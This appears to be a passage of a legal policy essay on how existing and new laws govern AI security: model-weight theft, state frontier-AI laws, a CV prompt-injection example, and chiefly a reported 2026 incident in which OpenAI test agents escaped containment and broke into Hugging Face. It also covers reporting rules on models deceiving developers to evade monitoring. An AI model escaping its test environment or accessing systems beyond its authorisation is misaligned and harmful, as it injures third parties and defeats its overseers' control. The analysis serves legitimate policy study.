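| AI Act, Article 15 | The seller | Make the system resilient, including against attacks specific to AI | 2 December 2027 |
| CRA, remaining rules | The seller | Build and maintain a secure product | 11 December 2027 |

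The clearest case of an AI-specific duty adding to existing law is a job applicant hiding an instruction in a CV for the model to rank it first. This leaks no data, but a data protection authority might still object, since the GDPR also protects the integrity of the systems that process personal data. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the trick much more directly, because the applicant has altered the system's output.

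If the applicant's text instead made the program email other people's CVs, the GDPR would already apply, and Article 15 of the AI Act would add less. If the seller offered the program only as a website, Article 15 would still apply, but the CRA generally would not.

Working out how these laws overlap takes a lot of work, even for specialists. Nannini and colleagues mapped nine types of AI agent against the AI Act and eight other sets of EU law, and advised companies to start by listing everything an agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. Making that list is good security practice anyway, but a small company may need a lawyer to work out which legal duties follow from it.

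### Stolen model weights

Stolen model weights are the hardest case for relying on existing law. If thieves copy only a frontier model's weights from its developer, the theft may expose no personal information, and so may not trigger state breach-notification laws. The FTC would have to show a likely and substantial injury to consumers, but any injury might come months later, from someone else's use of the model, and fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. Trade-secret law and the CFAA can be used to punish the thieves, but neither sets a standard for how well the developer must guard the weights. A publicly traded company might have to disclose a serious theft to investors, but that duty would not require it to prevent one.

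Developers already have an incentive to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable property, and the usual argument against such a duty is that this incentive is enough. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, accepted that the incentive exists but doubted that it is strong enough. A developer loses revenue if a rival state steals its model, but it does not bear the losses from a cyberattack that the state then carries out with it. Developers are also competing with one another, and one that slows down to improve security may fall behind those that do not. Former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax attitude to security as a result of this competition.

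California and the federal government have each come close to imposing a direct duty to protect model weights. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable technical and physical precautions against theft, suited to the threat from sophisticated attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule with security conditions for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but announced in May it would rescind the rule.

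### California, New York and Illinois

The three states that have since passed frontier AI laws took a milder approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. One is their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

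The law therefore requires developers to keep the security promises they publish, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A developer that promised to encrypt its weights and didn't could be fined up to $1 million, while one that promised very little and did it would probably comply. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, although the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

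New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates a rule-writing office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that enforces Part 500. The office may consider requiring further disclosures. It is doubtful that the office could use its general power to implement the Act to set a minimum standard for securing model weights, because the Act contains no such standard.

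The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's wording on weights almost exactly, but also requires an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer has followed its framework. All three laws let developers black out published details that would compromise their security, so the public may see only an outline of how a company protects its weights, but the Illinois auditor must have access to the full version.

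Illinois' frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register with the state. The duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms. Nee, a lawyer, overstated the law in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* by writing that developers must adopt safeguards for weights from 1 January 2027.

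The rules on frameworks apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue threshold spares small firms, but it also means that a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would not have to describe how it protects the model's weights, no matter how dangerous their theft might be.

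Legislators also reduced the maximum fines before the laws took effect. A California Assembly analysis records a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York. For any company large enough to be covered by these laws, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Supporters of these laws value their flexibility. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The speed of change is a good reason not to write encryption methods into a statute, but a weaker reason to omit any general standard, since what counted as "reasonable" precautions under SB 1047 could have changed with the technology too.

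### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues examined seven sets of security rules from other American industries, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They concluded that a security regime needs four things: a capable body to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. The state AI laws have penalties, and Illinois will have a way to verify compliance, but none of the laws sets its own security requirements.

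Several of the older regimes worked badly because one of these parts was weak, and an AI security law could easily fail in the same ways. The number of health-records investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose. The government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

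The study sets out four options. Congress could create a regulator to set security standards for high-risk developers and inspect them. The government could instead require good security only from developers that want to sell to federal agencies. Developers could run their own certification scheme, as the payment card industry does. Or they could regulate themselves while the government helped with intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

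The paper rated a regulator as the option likely to produce the strongest security, have the best chance of requiring defences against hostile states, and cost the industry most. It did not recommend one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI to be. The ratings are mostly judgements, because public data on security performance were too thin to show which regimes had worked best. Few of the 17 interviews were with people then working at AI companies.

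One objection to strict rules is that they may protect the leading developers from competition, because large companies can absorb the cost and small ones cannot. To address this, Mitch and colleagues recommended matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. The states' revenue threshold does this only crudely, since revenue measures what a company can afford but not how much damage its model could do.

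Another objection is that a duty to keep weights secret would amount to a ban on open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The three state laws avoid this by covering only "unreleased" weights. The EU's code of practice goes further and excuses developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one already available for download. Thieves have little reason to steal a model if they can download a better one free, but under this exemption each stronger open release leaves fewer closed models covered by the commitment.

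### The UK's voluntary code

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include assessing threats, protecting data and models, securing suppliers, testing, and monitoring how the system behaves. The code justifies treating AI separately by citing risks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, though much of its other guidance would suit any software.

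Most respondents to the government's 2024 consultation supported the plan. Critics asked for clearer instructions on who should do what, and warned about costs for small companies and overlap with other countries' standards. The government published an implementation guide alongside the code and took the principles to the standards body ETSI, which turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Following that standard does not create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 15. That presumption depends on the separate standard still in preparation.

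The more basic criticism is that companies can ignore the code. In 2018 the UK issued a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices which, like the AI code, had 13 parts and became a European standard. Too few manufacturers followed it, and since April 2024 the law has made a few of its basic measures mandatory, including a ban on universal default passwords. The AI code could develop the same way, and its main value would then be as a draft of later legislation.

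### China

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. This resembles Dempsey's idea of naming AI in an existing law, but the article mainly sets policy for the government and gives companies no specific duty to secure a model. The law's general security duties already applied to network operators, and the amendment raised the fines for breaking them.

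Technical standards contain the detailed requirements. A national standard for generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, covers training data, models and safety measures. For example, before using a source of training data, a company should sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have little choice about following it, because public chatbots must register with regulators, who use such standards in deciding whether to approve them.

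These rules are hard to compare with Western ones, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Much of the standard concerns what a chatbot may tell users, including about politics, and has little to do with keeping intruders out of systems. Still, China shows that a government can combine a general cybersecurity law with detailed AI standards and enforce those standards through licensing.

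### The industry's case for voluntary frameworks

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he declined to argue for or against particular policies but said that new AI capabilities do not demand "novel security practices". Most of the important protections, such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring, come from ordinary cybersecurity.

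Meserole also argued that the government should build on existing arrangements for sharing threat information, because this would be faster than creating new institutions. The forum's members already have an agreement to share such information with each other. Trade groups make similar arguments about speed, flexibility and expertise in their filings to governments. Companies can revise a voluntary framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and they employ many of the people who understand the systems best.

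The argument about expertise is persuasive as a reason to involve companies in writing standards, but not as a reason to make following them optional. Meserole also testified that models and the software around them can fail in unpredictable ways that "traditional security approaches were never designed to handle", which is some evidence for the other side. The industry is also divided over legislation. The California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53.

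The main reply is that voluntary promises are hard to enforce once keeping them becomes expensive. The FTC can treat a broken public promise about security as deception, but a company can avoid that risk by promising less or by withdrawing the promise first. Mitch and colleagues found that leading developers' frameworks relied on different standards and set different thresholds for tightening security, so even companies that keep their promises may offer quite different levels of protection.

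The electricity industry tried voluntary rules for years. Its standards body, NERC, could not make companies follow them, and some did not. NERC eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them and received it in 2005.

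## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach showed about the law, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. They left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No one at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Dempsey and Grotto had written about attacks on AI systems, but in this case AI systems carried out the attack. Most security duties require an organisation to protect its own systems and data from outsiders, whereas OpenAI had failed to stop its agents from breaking into another organisation's systems.

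Soon after the breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into the systems of three organisations during tests. By October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cited one count that put incidents in the tens of thousands.

### Hacking law and intent

The CFAA punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in or known about it at the time. Prosecutors would have had an easy case if OpenAI's employees, instead of its agents, had done the same things. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson,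 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human meant to break in, and that Congress may need to act now that AI agents are testing that assumption. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that the CFAA "as the statute exists today" would not be the place to look for a charge. In 2023, Musser and colleagues worried about the opposite gap, that the law might not cover a deliberate attack on an AI system if it involved no unauthorised access.

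Some lawyers think recklessness could take the place of intent. One part of the CFAA covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argued that this might cover a company that disabled safeguards, told a capable model to exploit software flaws and left the model some connection to the internet. They advised companies to record why they relaxed each safeguard and who approved the change, since a documented risk analysis can be a good defence.

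The wording is a problem for this theory. Recklessness replaces intent only for the damage, so someone must still have accessed the computer on purpose. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cited do not solve this problem, because both involved deliberate access. Robert Morris was convicted over a self-copying program he released in 1988. He had not meant to cause so much damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In the other case, a carmaker's software update had unintended effects, but the carmaker had chosen to send it.

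It is also debatable whether the test was reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, pointed out that developers routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and that OpenAI had tried to contain this one. That defence weakens with each new incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thought only the first company could plausibly say it had not known what its agents might do. Still, a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without intending a particular break-in.

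Prosecutors also cannot treat the agent as the offender. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop for its users, a federal appeals court ruled that a person, not the tool, does the "accessing", as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported. With a shopping agent, that person would most obviously be the customer who told it to buy something, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face.

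In a June executive order, President Trump had told the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it doesn't change what they must prove. Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if it sued OpenAI under the CFAA, because a victim can recover only for a violation of the Act.

Congress could create an offence of recklessly or negligently letting an AI system break into computers. Bailey doubted that rewriting the CFAA for AI would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Lowering the standard of intent across the whole Act could also put at legal risk the security researchers who already worry about the Act. A separate duty to contain agents during tests would avoid that problem, but it would be an AI-specific security duty, which Dempsey had hoped would not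 be needed.

### Incident reporting

California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", though only California's was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under any of them. The three laws share one definition with four categories of incident. The breach fell outside three of these categories because it did not cause the harm they require, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

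The fourth category needs no injury or damage, but it has three conditions:

- The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, which may count as deception, but they may have just been using every available means to complete the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company.

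Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest. The breach showed that the agents could carry out a complicated attack without help, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of misuse or error. The break-in also injured nobody and cost relatively little, whereas the laws are aimed at mass casualties or huge losses. A company's lawyers would therefore have a respectable argument for not reporting it. A regulator could reasonably disagree, since an agent that escapes a test and attacks someone else's systems is the kind of early warning regulators would want to hear about.

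The definition is also circular. A company need not report an incident unless it involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, but an official needs the details that a report would contain to decide whether it did. A company that does report can send little more than the date and a short summary.

Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report losing control of a model or having one stolen, even when no harm follows, and that agencies be able to revise the list of reportable events as they learn more. They also wanted closer legal scrutiny of models that a company uses internally, because these are often its most capable and may have fewer safeguards. To limit the burden, they suggested periodic confidential reports for most events and rapid notice only for the most serious. The case for a low reporting threshold is strong when each report takes so little effort, although officials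 would need enough staff to read them.

Ordinary breach-notification laws generally apply to an organisation whose systems or data an intruder has reached, which here was Hugging Face. OpenAI knew the most about the intruder but had no comparable duty to tell anyone.

### Consumer protection

State attorneys general could use broader laws. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, though they named no particular statute (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control. According to Dempsey, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California announced an investigation in early September and issued its own subpoena at the end of the month.

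The FTC was also investigating. In September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency would soon demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. An unfairness case over the breach would require proof of substantial injury to consumers, but the direct victim was a company.

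California sued on 16 November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which was written for AI or even for computers.

The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly promised secure test environments and constant oversight, then broke its internal policies and ignored signs that agents had already escaped. As with the FTC's early data-security cases, this claim would be much harder to bring against a developer that had promised less.

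Public nuisance law applies whether or not a company made any promises. It lets a court order whoever is responsible for a condition that threatens a whole community's safety or property to remove the danger. Bonta argues that careless testing of powerful agents endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out one against an opioid manufacturer.

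California Attorney General Bonta's case also avoids the CFAA's intent problem, because it depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack, not on whether anyone intended it. Bonta calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. No court has yet tested these allegations.

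OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, alleging that it answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, even an official with subpoena power struggled to learn how many incidents there had been, which supports a routine duty to report them.

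The Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by Public Citizen and two other groups, has filed a private suit aimed at the whole AI industry. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and lists incidents that include access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so these groups may struggle to show that they are entitled to sue.

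### Liability for unsafe software

Software makers have rarely paid for the harm that insecure products cause. Lawsuits over a breach usually face obstacles such as contract disclaimers and limits on negligence claims for financial losses. Courts have also often doubted that software counts as a "product" under product liability law, and the maker can blame the criminal who exploited the flaw.

Several of these defences would be weaker for OpenAI. A licence that customers accept gives little protection against claims from a third party whose systems the agents enter, and OpenAI had no outside criminal to blame. But Hugging Face's losses may have been purely financial, and a court would first have to decide that OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

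The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI agents fit tort law badly because they can produce results that nobody programmed or expected. That is a serious problem for claims that depend on intent, but less so for negligence, which does not require it. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have foreseen this kind of harm and taken more precautions. Evidence of earlier escapes would matter a great deal.

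In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure the models deserved the comparison. In most American states, a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, so the comparison is harsher than it sounds. Nelson's version is closer to negligence because it depends on the cage being unlocked. The stricter rule, called strict liability, would be closer to what the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2024.

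Dempsey had proposed a middle course for software in a 2024 paper for Lawfare. Makers would be liable if a product fell below a minimum standard, however carefully it was made. Above that minimum, a maker that had followed good development practices would have a safe harbor from liability. A company could, for example, be liable for shipping a fixed password that anyone can look up, while a careful company whose product had an obscure flaw would be protected.

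The proposal would suit cases where a company sells an AI system with careless access controls. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because OpenAI had not sold the unreleased model involved to anyone. Any fault lay in how OpenAI ran a test. Legislators could also set minimum standards for tests, such as a working alarm for when an agent reaches the internet, but these would again be AI-specific rules.

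The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar limit. It covers products, expressly including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Poor cybersecurity can count as a defect. But Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property, or lost data that they did not use for professional purposes. The directive would be more useful to a family that lost its photographs because of a defect in a released AI assistant.

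### How much new law?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, drew the most cautious lesson from the breach. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* that long-established practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or reduced the harm. They wanted new legislation to focus on gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with other people's security. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers did not detect most of the recent incidents until long afterwards.

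The breach supports Dempsey's view that AI security is mostly ordinary security. It gives less support to the view that existing law is enough, because the law doesn't require every well-known security practice. OpenAI could have monitored its tests better, but no American law clearly required it to do so to protect Hugging Face.

Other writers worried about how people described the problem. Klonick warned that hype about AI leads to the wrong fixes. For example, a law designed to stop AI systems from plotting an escape might neglect routine safeguards such as monitoring logs. Fidler and Kristoffersen warned that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about policy. Security experts can say how to isolate such a test better, but their expertise alone cannot settle whether a company should run it at all or how much risk outsiders should bear.

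Members of Congress took up the question at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Representative Eric Burlison noted that laws already prohibit fraud, theft and unauthorised access, and asked where they fall short before Congress writes new ones. For unauthorised access, the gap is that the CFAA does not clearly apply when no person intended the access.

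Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist who defends existing law, called Section 5 the main enforcement tool. But he conceded that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, there could be "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI". Defining that duty clearly would take a lot of work, as the LabMD ruling showed.

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted mandatory safeguards for frontier developers, including testing, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology focused on reporting, noting that the government had still not implemented the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Implementing it would help the government see attacks on hospitals or power companies,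 whether or not AI was involved, but would not clearly require a developer to report that its own agent had attacked someone else.

Several bills in Congress address AI agents more directly. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards and guidelines for securing them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The AI AGENT Act would require covered agents to act within limits their users have authorised and to keep records of what they do. Those records could help investigators, but an agent in a developer's internal test may have no user in the ordinary sense to authorise its limits.

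The AI Kill Switch Act, which has larger penalties, would require companies to be able to stop a model and cut off its users. It would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* describes fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Being able to stop a model would have done little good in July, because OpenAI did not know that one needed to be stopped. Australia is also planning its own duties.

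While these proposals would add duties, the White House may be softening existing ones. On 13 November its AI task force called for leniency towards victims of AI-powered attacks. Leniency is easier to defend for a company like Hugging Face, which managed to detect an attacker that took some 17,000 actions in a few days, than for a company that ignored warnings about an old flaw. The call does not bind state regulators, so New York's DFS could still penalise a bank for weak access controls after an AI-powered attack. At the federal level, a victim's duty to provide reasonable security could become less demanding in practice without any change to the law.
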